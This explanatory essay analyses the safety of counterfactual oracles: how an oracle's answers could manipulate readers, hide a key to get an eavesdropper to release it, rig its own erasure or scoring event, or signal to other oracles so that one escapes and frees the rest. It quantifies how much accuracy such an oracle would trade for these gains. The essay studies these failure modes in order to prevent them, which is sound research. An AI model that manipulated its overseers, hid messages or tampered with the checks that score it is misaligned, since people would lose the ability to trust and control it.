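# Why a counterfactual oracle is safe only if it cannot influence its own erasure event

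## How an oracle that is scored only on unread answers works

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The appeal is that people make every decision and the machine only informs them. The idea is still in use. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) places its proposal within a current programme for "Scientist AIs", which predict and never act.

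*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017, revised June 2018; later papers credit Armstrong and O'Rorke jointly) proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward for accuracy only in the rare episodes where nobody reads its answer. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle gets the same reward whatever it wrote. The aim is to leave it with nothing to gain from influencing its readers.

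### Why an ordinary oracle may gain by influencing its readers

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trader who asks an oracle for the price of a stock one week from now, where the oracle's reward depends on whether its answer turns out right. Everyone who hears the answer trades on it, which may spoil a forecast that would have been right if kept secret. Their reaction may also make a forecast come true. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, investors may lose confidence and pull out, bankrupting the company. The oracle then gets full reward for predicting an event that its own answer caused.

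Even an oracle with no interest in companies has an incentive to influence the outcome if its reward depends on being correct and its answer can affect that outcome. The incentive disappears when the answer has no such effect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that in ordinary supervised learning, where a system trains on examples whose correct answers are already on file, the system's output does not affect the labels, so it cannot improve its score by influencing them. The problem arises when the label is created only after people have acted on the prediction.

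One might hope to fix this with a better scoring formula. Forecasting research has a standard tool for eliciting honest forecasts, the proper scoring rule: a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the tool works only if the forecast leaves the outcome alone. In one of their examples a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the real probability becomes

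p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the actual probability of a run after readers react. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard proper rule, the first and last each have an expected score of 0.82, and the middle one has 0.52. The AI therefore expects the same score whether its announcement leaves the bank probably safe or probably ruined. Its expected score is highest, at 0.892, if it declares a run certain, because the readers' reaction then raises the actual probability to 94.6%. An AI that maximised this score would overstate the danger and usually bring about a run on its bank.

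That function is invented, and a different one would give different numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that when the readers' reaction comes from a reasonably smooth random distribution, the best-scoring forecast (leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty) almost never equals the probability that results from announcing it. Chan (2022) likewise finds in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

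Armstrong worries that a sufficiently capable oracle might find an argument that persuades its operator, whom he calls Alice, to let it out of confinement, after which it could secure maximal reward. Nobody knows how long such an argument would have to be, or how easily people would fall for it. He assumes the worst and replaces the argument with a secret key of unknown length, which the oracle tries to pass to an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees whatever Alice sees. (Eve can also stand for the part of Alice's own mind that is open to manipulation.) Alice must then get a useful answer from the oracle without giving it a reason to hide the key in that answer. One of Armstrong's two solutions restricts the oracle to a list of permitted answers that is too short to carry the key. The other, the counterfactual oracle, puts no such limit on the answers but lets Alice control when the oracle can receive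 any reward.

### One episode in order

1. Alice asks her question by specifying a quantity F, say a company's profit next year. She has to define F completely, so that a machine can later establish its value without her help. If she wants to know whether something will happen, she sets F to 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and the expected value of F is then the probability.
2. The oracle outputs a number o, and the system stores a copy internally.
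3. A random draw decides whether the erasure event, E, is to happen. Alice sets its probability low.
4. If there is no erasure, which is the usual case, the oracle immediately receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read o.
5. If there is an erasure, the output never leaves the box, and neither Alice nor Eve sees it. An automatic system, the recorder, waits for the outcome, takes the value of F from a source fixed in advance, writes it down as f, computes a score S(f, o) and delivers that score as the reward. The episode ends there. Alice, meanwhile, has to refrain from asking the question again until the recorder has finished.

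In step 4 the order matters a great deal. Suppose o does contain the key. Eve reads it, but the oracle's episode has already closed with a reward of 0, and nothing that Eve does afterwards can add to it. In step 5 the oracle does have something to gain from the state of the world, but its answer has no reader through whom to change it. Everitt and colleagues call the two branches "read mode" and "reward mode", and sum up the arrangement by saying that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. (In their version the coin flip comes straight after the query, and the reward in the unread branch is simply 1 or −1.)

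The oracle also has to choose o without knowing whether anyone will read it. If it knew that people would read the answer, every possible answer would earn it zero reward, and it would have no incentive to be accurate. Readers get a careful answer only because, when the oracle chose it, there was a small chance that it would go unread and be scored.

### The reward, and the answer that maximises it

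Write I_E for a variable that equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R' = I_E · S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong gives a recipe for such rules. Take any strictly convex, differentiable function g (a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere) and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g'(o).

Let μ be the forecaster's expectation of F. The expected score is g(o) + (μ − o) g'(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to g at o. Because g bends upward, the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o. The expected score therefore reaches its maximum, g(μ), only when o equals μ.

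With g(o) = o², the formula gives 2oF − o². This differs from the squared-error score, −(F − o)², only by the term F², which doesn't affect the choice of o if the forecaster cannot influence F. Suppose F will be 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 3. The expected squared-error score is −21 for a report of 3, −25 for a report of 5, and −30 for a report of 0. Moving the report away from 3 in either direction lowers the expected score.

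Now put this inside R'. Read episodes contribute zero, so the expected reward is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E],

the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. As long as the answer cannot change P(E), that factor is a positive constant and has no bearing on which o is best. And since nobody sees o in an erased episode, o has no effect there on F either: E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. What remains is an ordinary forecasting problem under a proper scoring rule, and its solution is

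o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

The same reward works for more complex questions. Alice can ask for several quantities at once, using a single erasure event and adding up their scores. She can also ask which value of some variable X is most likely. The oracle outputs a value x and a probability o, and the recorder scores o against whether X turned out to equal x. The best expected score for a given x is g of its true probability, so if g is increasing, the oracle does best by choosing the most probable x.

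Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the counterfactual answer is also easier to interpret, because it estimates what would have happened had nobody seen the prediction. An ordinary predictor looks for an answer that remains correct after it has influenced events, and people who don't understand the world very well have little idea what such an answer might be. He suggests comparing the two predictions for the same question, since the gap between them measures how manipulative the ordinary one could be.

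### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong tried the scheme on a small artificial problem. There are 26 companies, one for each letter of the alphabet, and each company's profit is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean profit is 23 for the first company and falls by one with each letter, down to −2 for the last. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode it forecasts the profit of a randomly chosen company.

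In an erased episode, the company earns the profit it drew, which is its unread profit. In a read episode, it earns 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. If the unread profit is 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learns only from erased episodes.

Training reduced the error on erased episodes, but the error on read episodes never fell below a certain level. A network that has learned a company's unread profit exactly has zero error when nobody reads the forecast. When somebody reads it, the company earns 1.3 times the forecast, so the forecast is off by 30% of the unread profit. The squared error then averages about 15 across the 26 mean profits. Early in training, the error was smaller on read episodes, because reading even a random forecast moves the profit some way towards it.

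An oracle that reports the unread profit can never predict the final profit correctly once people know its prediction, as Armstrong remarks, unless the profit is zero. A different forecast can be correct, however. If the unread profit is 6 and the oracle announces 10.5, the company earns 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, exactly as forecast. An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after people have read its answer, would therefore have a strong incentive to announce 10.5. This self-fulfilling forecast happens to make the company richer, but the scoring doesn't require that, and in the bank example the self-fulfilling forecast left the bank worse off.

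The counterfactual oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its forecast, so the forecast may be wrong once people do read it. Heitzig thinks this makes the question fundamentally mistaken. A person who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and if the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. He would prefer the oracle to predict what happens after the answer is read, and to report a set of values fixed by a rule set in advance, so that it has no choice between self-fulfilling answers.

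The objection is correct about what the answer means, but how much this matters depends on the question. An investor who hears "6" and knows roughly how the market reacts to the oracle can work out 7.8 for herself. If she has no idea how the market reacts, she only has a number for a situation she is not in. The design is of little use for questions that are mostly about the reaction, such as whether there will be a panic if the oracle's forecast becomes public.

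### What the design takes for granted

Armstrong assumes that confinement is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. He also assumes that the oracle aims only at the current episode's reward. He writes that there is no safety if this second assumption fails entirely, because an oracle that valued later episodes could leak the key bit by bit.

The scoring needs protection as well. In an erased episode, the oracle's whole reward depends on the value the recorder writes down for F. Alice could supply that value herself, but she would need great discipline to judge the outcome dispassionately, without knowing what the oracle had predicted. The design therefore gives the job to a machine, so Armstrong requires Alice to specify F carefully and fully in her question. Even with a complete definition, the oracle could earn a high score without forecasting F accurately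 if its answer could affect what the recorder writes down.

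## The four conditions behind the safety argument

The safety argument can fail if the answer can influence the recorder, but it can also fail in other ways. One way to find them is to write down the oracle's expected reward without assuming that any part of it is independent of the answer, then work out what must be true for E(F | E) to be the best answer.

Once the oracle has output o, erasure happens with probability P(E | o), and the recorder delivers the score S(f, o). Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle receives some reward r. The expected reward is

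V(o) = P(E | o) · E[S(f, o) | E, o] + (1 − P(E | o)) · E[r | not E, o].

In an ordinary forecasting problem, the answer o is used only in the scoring rule, which compares it with the outcome. Here o also appears to the right of every conditioning bar, and each appearance could give the oracle a reason other than accuracy to choose an answer.

### Taking the answer out of the formula

Four conditions remove these dependences. (Their names are not standard in the literature.) The constant-reward condition requires that nothing the oracle does changes its reward in read episodes. Then r is a constant, c, and the formula becomes

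V(o) = c + P(E | o) · (E[S(f, o) | E, o] − c).

Armstrong sets c to 0, so the read episodes contribute nothing. But P(E | o) still multiplies the score, and the oracle could still gain by changing it. The fixed-chance condition requires that the answer does not change the probability of erasure. Writing p for that fixed probability, which has to be above zero, gives

V(o) = (1 − p) · c + p · E[S(f, o) | E, o].

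Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant does not change which answer is best, so only the expected score in erased episodes matters. That score still depends on what the recorder writes down. The honest-record condition requires that f equals F and that the reward delivered is the score computed from it, so S(f, o) becomes S(F, o).

Last comes the isolation condition: once erasure has happened, the answer does not affect F. E(F | E, o) is then simply E(F | E), and because the scoring rule is proper, that is the best answer. (This last step needs slightly more than isolation, for a reason that only shows up when the draw and the outcome depend on the same coin.)

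Under the squared-error score, moving the report a distance d away from E(F | E) lowers the expected reward by p · d². An oracle that hid a message in the digits after the third decimal place would move its report by less than 0.001. If p, the chance of erasure, is 1%, its expected reward would fall by less than a hundred-millionth of a point. When all four conditions hold, the oracle has no reason to hide a message there, but the penalty is so small that a very slight breach of one condition could give it a reason.

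Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a more general version of the result. They call an event unriggable if, from any point in the agent's history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. If an agent that maximises some reward R is given a constant reward instead whenever an unriggable event Z happens, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R and believes Z is impossible. For example, an agent that gets a fixed reward if a coin lands heads, whatever it does, will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

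The proof is similar to the derivation above. Here, Z is the event that people read the answer and R is the score, so the oracle answers as if nobody would read its answer.

### What Armstrong states, and what each failure costs

The theorem explicitly assumes the fixed-chance condition, which is that the probability of E is the same for every answer. Armstrong's oracle paper requires only that E have a low probability. It then argues that the factor I_E makes the oracle optimize E(F | E) instead of E(F), but that step is valid only if the fixed-chance condition holds.

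Everitt and colleagues' diagrams of the design leave the same gap. In read mode they cut the arrows leading into the reward, and in reward mode they cut the arrow from the answer to the state of the world. Each diagram takes the mode as given, so neither can show an arrow from the answer to the coin. The omission is understandable, since a machine's output normally doesn't affect a coin flip. If the condition fails, the oracle immediately becomes less accurate, because it chooses its answer partly to change how often it earns a score. It also becomes less safe if it changes that chance by influencing people or equipment outside the box.

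Armstrong explicitly states the constant-reward condition, which is that the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends before Alice reads anything. A failure of this condition would be serious because, with a 1% chance of erasure, read episodes carry 99 times the weight of erased ones. A manipulative answer that lost a whole point in erased episodes would still raise the oracle's expected score if it gained slightly more than 0.01 in read ones.

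The condition depends on the oracle caring about nothing beyond the current episode. In the comments under *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design in 2017, one reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the key, knowing that Alice will eventually read it. Armstrong replied that he was assuming the reward is episodic. Asked whether this simply assumes that the AI will play nice, he answered that people give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can make it episodic.

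That shows that such a reward can be defined, but not that a trained system will pursue it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes use "myopia" to mean caring only about the current prediction. They thought myopia was a plausible default result of many training procedures, but knew of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

Armstrong also states the isolation condition, but he treats it as part of the definition of "erasure". In a real system, somebody has to make sure that the answer doesn't get out. If it leaks, the oracle again has an ordinary oracle's incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, and has it in the only episodes that are rewarded. In Armstrong's experiment with the companies, an oracle whose answers leaked during erasure would do best by announcing the self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5 instead of 6, the profit when nobody reads the prediction.

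Making erasure rare does not limit the damage from a leak. The oracle writes one answer before the draw, so people in the 99% of episodes without erasure also read anything it writes to exploit a leak in the other 1%. A leak therefore makes the oracle both less safe and less accurate.

Armstrong states the honest-record condition only in part. In his design the recorder gives the oracle a reward of S(f, o), but his derivation uses S(F, o), so he assumes that the recorded f agrees with F. The effect of a disagreement depends on whether the oracle's answer can influence it. If the source always overstates profits by 2, the oracle reports 8 for a company that will make 6. People get a wrong number, but the oracle has no reason to influence anything. If the answer can change f, or the reward itself, then the best answer for the oracle is the one with the most favourable effect on the record.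 That answer may contain no information about the company, and nothing constrains its other effects on readers.

### A fixed chance is not quite enough

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. The paper defines a learning process as one that takes the complete history of an agent's actions and observations and assigns probabilities to the reward functions the agent might be meant to maximise. It then defines two properties that such a process can have.

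It is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference, on average, to what it learns. Write e(h) for the average of the candidate reward functions after a complete history h, weighted by their probabilities. From any partial history h', the sum

Σ_h P(h | h', π, ξ) · e(h)

must then be the same for every policy π, where ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in.

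It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function. There has to be a fixed rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ),

where ρ is the learning process. The agent's history enters only through the last factor, as evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not hold.

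Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as the reward function for life. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

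Suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent does not change the odds, and the process is unriggable. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the outcome still depends on whom the child asks. No fixed rule for that environment can make both answers certain, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

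They also trained agents on a small grid version of the story, in which a banker's reward for reaching the money is 10, a doctor's for reaching the stethoscope is 1, and each turn costs 0.1. With the four combinations equally likely, the ordinary agent learned to ask the father because he stood closer. The agent estimated this policy's value at 5.2, but it was worth only 2.45 when measured by the mother's answer, which the experimenters had fixed as the correct one. An agent whose reward function was whatever the mother would say learned to go to her and earned 5.0. The ordinary agent therefore did worse by asking the closer parent, even though its choice did not change the odds of "banker" and "doctor".

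In their chess example, a fair coin decides whether an agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap them, because it would then be rewarded for losing, and losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

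The same thing can happen to an oracle. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a company gets a loan. On heads, the company gets the loan and its profit has mean 6 and variance 1. On tails, it gets no loan and its profit has mean 3 and variance 9. The same coin also serves as the draw for erasure, but because of a wiring fault, heads triggers erasure if the oracle's answer is even, and tails triggers it if the answer is odd. The oracle answers in whole numbers, and the recorder uses the squared-error score.

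| Answer | Side that triggers erasure | Company's profit in the erased episode | Expected score | Company's profit when people read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Heads | mean 6, variance 1 | −1 | mean 3, variance 9 |
| 3 | Tails | mean 3, variance 9 | −9 | mean 6, variance 1 |

These are the best even answer and the best odd one. Both have a 1/2 chance of erasure, and the answer doesn't affect whether the company gets its loan or how much it earns. The recorder is honest, and the reward in read episodes is constant. All four conditions hold as worded, but the oracle can still choose to earn its score in the world that is easier to predict, which it does by answering 6. If a separate coin had controlled erasure, its best answer would have been 4 or 5, on either side of the overall mean of 4.5, with an expected score of −7.5.

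The readers therefore get a misleading forecast. They see the answer of 6 only when the coin has landed tails, and in that case the company has no loan and its expected profit is 3.

The derivation went wrong where it replaced E(F | E, o) with E(F | E). Isolation guarantees that the answer does not change F in any given world. But E(F | E, o) is an average over the worlds in which erasure happens, and the parity of the answer changed which worlds those are. To put it exactly, let w stand for everything that is settled independently of the answer, including how the coin lands, and let e(w, o) be 1 if erasure happens in world w after answer o, and 0 if it does not. The fixed-chance condition requires only that

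Σ_w P(w) · e(w, o)

be the same for every o. The last step of the derivation goes through if e(w, o) itself does not depend on o, in which case erasure is uninfluenceable as well as unriggable. An unriggable draw can also be good enough on its own if the coin bears on nothing else that affects the score. Choosing between heads and tails is useless when the company and the recorder are the same after either.

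The distinction between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes matters despite a theorem that connects them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same average reward, and therefore the same best policy, as some uninfluenceable process defined over a larger set of environments. Because the best policy is the same, the chess player still throws its games, and the matching process has reward functions that nobody intended. For the child with four equally likely combinations of answers, one such process has a reward function of one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's in the environment where both parents say "banker".

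Armstrong and colleagues also show how to use a counterfactual to make a process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had it never been switched on, writing its own message gains it nothing. They regard the counterfactual oracle as a version of this idea. However, the oracle earns its score in episodes where erasure really happens, so a physical event has to bring about the situation that the envelope instruction only describes, and the oracle must have no influence over that event.

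### Predicting erasure, and being correlated with it

An oracle may be able to predict erasure without influencing it. Suppose the chance of erasure is usually 1%, but the oracle observes a signal x from which it can tell that the chance this time is 50%. Its best answer is then E(F | E, x), an honest forecast that uses the signal, and its incentive to be accurate is fifty times stronger than usual. A signal that erasure is less likely than usual weakens the incentive, but the best answer is still honest. The incentive disappears only if the chance is exactly zero.

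Making the draw late partly protects against influence because the result can't be observed in advance, though a predictable generator would undo much of the benefit. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a related scheme, in which people label a random subset of a learning system's decisions and use them as training data. The subset is chosen after the system has made its decisions, so any of them might be labelled.

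Erasure can also be correlated with the outcome. Suppose the wiring in the company loan example is repaired so that heads always triggers erasure, whatever the answer. The oracle now has no influence on erasure, and it honestly reports E(F | E), which is 6. But people read that answer only when the coin has landed tails, and then the company's expected profit is 3. The design is as safe as before, but the forecast is too high by 3 on average for everyone who sees it. Alice should therefore use a draw that has nothing to do with her question.

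### When the answer is evidence about other oracles

So far, P(E | o) has stood for the answer's effect on the chance of erasure. But it is a conditional probability, so it can also vary with o because the answer is evidence about something else. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes the two schools of thought on whether effects or evidence should guide a choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what the agent believes it would cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates it by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, including connections through things the choice cannot change.

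A later commenter under *Oracle paper* built an objection on this. Consider a set K of outputs that each improve the odds of release for all future oracles, for instance by getting one oracle freed, which then takes power and frees the rest. Let K* be the event that some other oracle output a member of K before ours was switched on, and O(K) the event that ours does so now. There may be a problem if our oracle believes that

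P(K* | O(K)) > P(K*).

The oracle might well believe this, since earlier oracles in an equivalent situation would probably have reasoned similarly. Giving such an answer raises its estimate that an earlier oracle has already taken power and will free it in the few moments before its episode ends. The commenter stressed that the answer changes the oracle's best guess about the past, not the past itself. That change is enough to make the expected reward in read episodes vary with the answer.

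Even a small rise in the oracle's estimate that it is about to be freed could favor an answer from K. As an invented example, suppose that erasure has a 1% chance, that an answer from K loses one point if erasure happens, and that a freed oracle gets 100 points. Suppose also that giving such an answer raises the oracle's estimate that it is about to be freed from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the oracle treats its answer as evidence about whether it will be freed, the answer gains about 0.1 points in expectation and loses 0.01. If the oracle considers only the answer's effects, the answer gains nothing, because the earlier oracles have already acted.

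So the reply to the objection depends on the oracle's decision theory. An oracle that uses causal decision theory has no reason to give the answer, but one that uses evidential decision theory may have a strong reason. Engineers can meet the causal form of the four conditions by blocking the answer and protecting the draw and the recorder. The evidential form also depends on what the oracle believes about systems that resemble it, and shielding the box doesn't change those beliefs.

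Assuming that a reward ends with the episode does not help here. As Rubi and Johannes point out, an oracle that considers such non-causal connections can give up some accuracy now because doing so indicates that its other predictions will help in the same way. They hoped that training would produce a causal reasoner by default, since the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the system predicts. But a capable oracle that considers non-causal connections would give the same answers on that data and different ones only when it had something to gain, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an oracle is a causal reasoner.

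Even causal reasoning leaves a difficulty when several oracles are in use. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer will go unread, while knowing that people will see the other one's. Armstrong's company shows where this can lead. With an unread profit of 6, it earns 4.2 plus 60% of whatever forecast people read. If the second oracle announces 6, the first should predict 7.8. The second should then predict 8.88, and the first 9.528. They settle near 10.5, the same self-fulfilling forecast that an ordinary oracle would announce. (With independent draws and a 1% chance of erasure for each, the exact figure is about 10.4.)

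Neither oracle has influenced its own erasure or the profit it is scored on. Each honestly forecasts a world in which people read the other's answer. If a single draw withheld both answers, both oracles would report 6. Rival companies would have to agree to share that draw, and an oracle belonging to neither could still undermine the arrangement.

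## What the oracle gains by changing the chance of erasure

Imagine that the oracle's answer can change how often erasure happens, whether through faulty wiring, a weak random number generator or a person who reads it. The other three conditions hold, and read episodes pay 0. The answer also has no effect on the kind of world in which erasure happens, so in erased episodes F has the same mean, m, and the same variance whatever the oracle reports. (The calculations below do not come from the literature. They apply ordinary algebra to the reward formula, with invented figures except where a source is named.)

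If the oracle's output o can affect the chance of the erasure event E, its expected reward is P(E | o) times its expected score in an erased episode. An episode in which the output is read gives a reward of 0, so the oracle gains by making erasure more likely if its expected score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The zero point of the scoring rule, which doesn't matter when the chance of erasure is fixed, therefore determines whether the oracle benefits from raising or lowering that chance.

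### Two scoring rules that are no longer equivalent

The rules −(F − o)² and 2Fo − o² differ only by F², over which, as Armstrong notes, the oracle has no influence. That is true of F² itself. But the oracle collects its score only in erased episodes, so the two rewards differ by I_E · F², which has an expected value of

P(E | o) · E(F² | E).

Even if the oracle cannot change a company's profit, it can still change how often the square of that profit is added to its reward if it can influence the chance of erasure.

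When the oracle reports m, its average reward is minus the variance of F under the first rule and m² under the second. For a company whose profit has mean 6 and variance 1, these averages are −1 and 36. The first rule therefore gives the oracle a reason to avoid erasure, and the second gives it a reason to cause erasure.

Under the second rule, the incentive depends on how Alice words her question. If she asks by how much the profit will exceed 6, the honest answer is 0 and its expected score is 0, so an honest oracle gains nothing from more erasure. If she asks for the profit itself, the 36 points are available again.

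Armstrong's general recipe also leaves open whether the oracle gains by raising or lowering the chance of erasure. The expected score of an honest answer is g(m), where g only has to be smooth and bend upwards. Both o² and o² − 100 qualify, but the second turns the company's 36 points into −64.

A robot in a paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows what an agent does when the event increases its reward. The robot is supposed to give wristbands at a concert only to people old enough to drink, and it later serves at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses a point if a human check finds that it made a mistake at the door, but only 1% of people are checked. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everyone a wristband. In their example, someone who looks too young is too young two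 times out of three, but giving that person a wristband still earns the robot about 0.99 points on average, while refusing earns it nothing.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes the opposite incentive, to avoid being scored on something uncertain, in forecasters whose predictions decide what somebody does. In an example from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the decision maker picks the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, which is worse but easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

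An oracle scored by −(F − o)² can guarantee itself the maximum score, 0, by avoiding erasure. An episode in which its forecast is read scores 0 regardless of the forecast, while an episode with an erasure scores 0 only if the forecast is perfect.

### How much accuracy the oracle will give up

Add a constant bonus c to the squared-error score, so that an erased episode pays c − (F − o)² and a read episode still pays 0. Let F have variance 4, and let the chance of erasure be 1% if the oracle answers honestly. An answer that is wrong by d, meaning that it lies a distance d from m, has an expected reward of

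P(E | o) · (c − 4 − d²).

The table compares honesty with two dishonest answers, one that makes erasure rarer and one that makes it more common.

| Bonus c | Honest answer, 1% chance of erasure | Wrong by 5, chance cut to 0.1% | Wrong by 2, chance raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.029 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.019 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.025 | −2.0 |

With no bonus, the oracle does better with an answer that is wrong by 5 than with the honest answer, because it faces a loss only a tenth as often. With a bonus of 10, it does better with an answer that is wrong by 2, because that answer gets scored fifty times as often. With a bonus of 4, the expected reward is −P(E | o) · d², which is never above zero. The honest answer earns zero, so no answer can beat it, however that answer changes the chance of erasure. An answer that made erasure impossible would tie with it.

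To generalise this, write v for the variance and p for the chance of erasure after the dishonest answer. The oracle prefers that answer to honesty if

p · (c − v − d²) > 0.01 · (c − v).

If c is greater than v, erasure pays, and rearranging gives

d² < (c − v)(1 − 0.01/p).

The right-hand side never reaches c − v, even if the answer makes erasure certain. With a bonus of 10 and a variance of 4, the oracle will accept an error of up to 2.44.

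If c is less than v, erasure costs, and the condition becomes

d² < (v − c)(0.01/p − 1).

The error the oracle can accept grows without limit as p, the chance of erasure, falls towards zero, so an oracle that can make its own scoring very unlikely has almost no reason to be accurate. With no bonus, an answer that cuts the chance of erasure to 0.1% is worth giving if it is wrong by less than 6, and one that cuts it to one in a million is worth giving if it is wrong by less than about 200.

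A bonus increases the reward the oracle can gain by changing the chance of erasure. Without one, it can gain at most 0.04 points, the amount it expects to lose by being honest. With a bonus of 10, it could gain up to 5.94 points by giving the honest answer in a way that made erasure certain. A perfect maximiser would pursue either gain, but the difference might matter for a system in which other motives or training pressures compete with the reward.

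Even a small effect on the chance of erasure can change the oracle's best answer. Suppose the chance rises by 1% of its value (from 1% to 1.01%) for each unit added to the forecast. With a bonus of 10, the oracle's best answer is then about 0.03 too high. Hiding a message after the third decimal place would benefit the oracle even if the message raised the chance of erasure by only about one part in six million.

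When the oracle gains from erasure, these bounds limit how wrong its answer can be, but not how much harm the answer can do or what the oracle might do to people or equipment to cause an erasure. A forecast that is correct to three decimal places could contain a message that persuades a technician to tamper with the draw, while a forecast that is wrong by 200 might be so absurd that everyone ignores it.

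### Which systems would respond to the incentive

So far we have assumed that the oracle maximises expected reward, but a trained system may not. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, in machine-learning terms, erasure means that developers use the episode for training. The chance of erasure is therefore the chance that the system learns from the episode.

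Ordinary supervised training takes an erased episode, measures the squared error and adjusts the network to reduce it. Because this calculation starts after the draw, it includes neither the bonus nor P(E | o) and doesn't directly reward an answer for having changed the draw. But if training by trial and error strengthens whatever answers came before a high reward, and erasure increases the reward, it also strengthens answers that cause erasure.

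Hudson lists several ways in which a predictor could still influence outcomes under supervised training, even though the training signal doesn't pass through them. The model may search for the answer with the best expected score. Developers may choose among models by their results, which favours any that happen to steer events. A model may also learn from historical data, which it could not influence, and then apply what it learned where it can influence outcomes. In the first case, the arithmetic above applies directly, and the bonus affects the model's choice of answer even though the training step left it out.

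### Why the right bonus is hard to find

The bonus that removes the incentive equals the variance of F in erased episodes. Giving the oracle a reward of −4 in every read episode, and leaving the score unchanged, would have the same effect as a bonus of 4. Either way, an honest oracle expects the same reward from a read episode as from an erased one, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of erasure.

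Alice therefore has to know, before she asks, how uncertain the oracle will be about the answer. For a yes-or-no question about an event with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a chance of 10% or 90%. Anyone who could supply the exact bonus would already know the probability, except for whether it was q or 1 − q.

Changing the scoring rule can't avoid the problem by giving every honest forecast the same expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, consider forecasts that give a probability for every possible outcome. They prove that a rule is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score, exactly when the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the true probabilities. A strictly convex function cannot be constant,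 so an honest forecaster will always expect a higher score on some questions than on others. Adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome keeps the rule proper but does not remove this difference, because the bonus's expected value is linear in the probabilities and the total expected score remains strictly convex.

The bonus has to match the variance that remains given everything the oracle knows. Past records are the obvious source for an estimate, though they show only how much F has varied. Gneiting and Raftery describe how weather forecasters use a reference forecast based on the historical record, such as past temperatures in Seattle on 4 July, because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. If profits have varied with variance 4 and the oracle has learned of a contract that reduces the variance to 1, a bonus of 4 is too high by 3. If bad news has left this year's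 profit unusually uncertain, the same bonus could be too low.

The oracle can't be trusted to report its own variance, because if the reported figure became the bonus, it would report the largest number it could. A separate oracle might supply the figure, but if that oracle is also scored only after an erasure that its answer can affect, it needs its own bonus.

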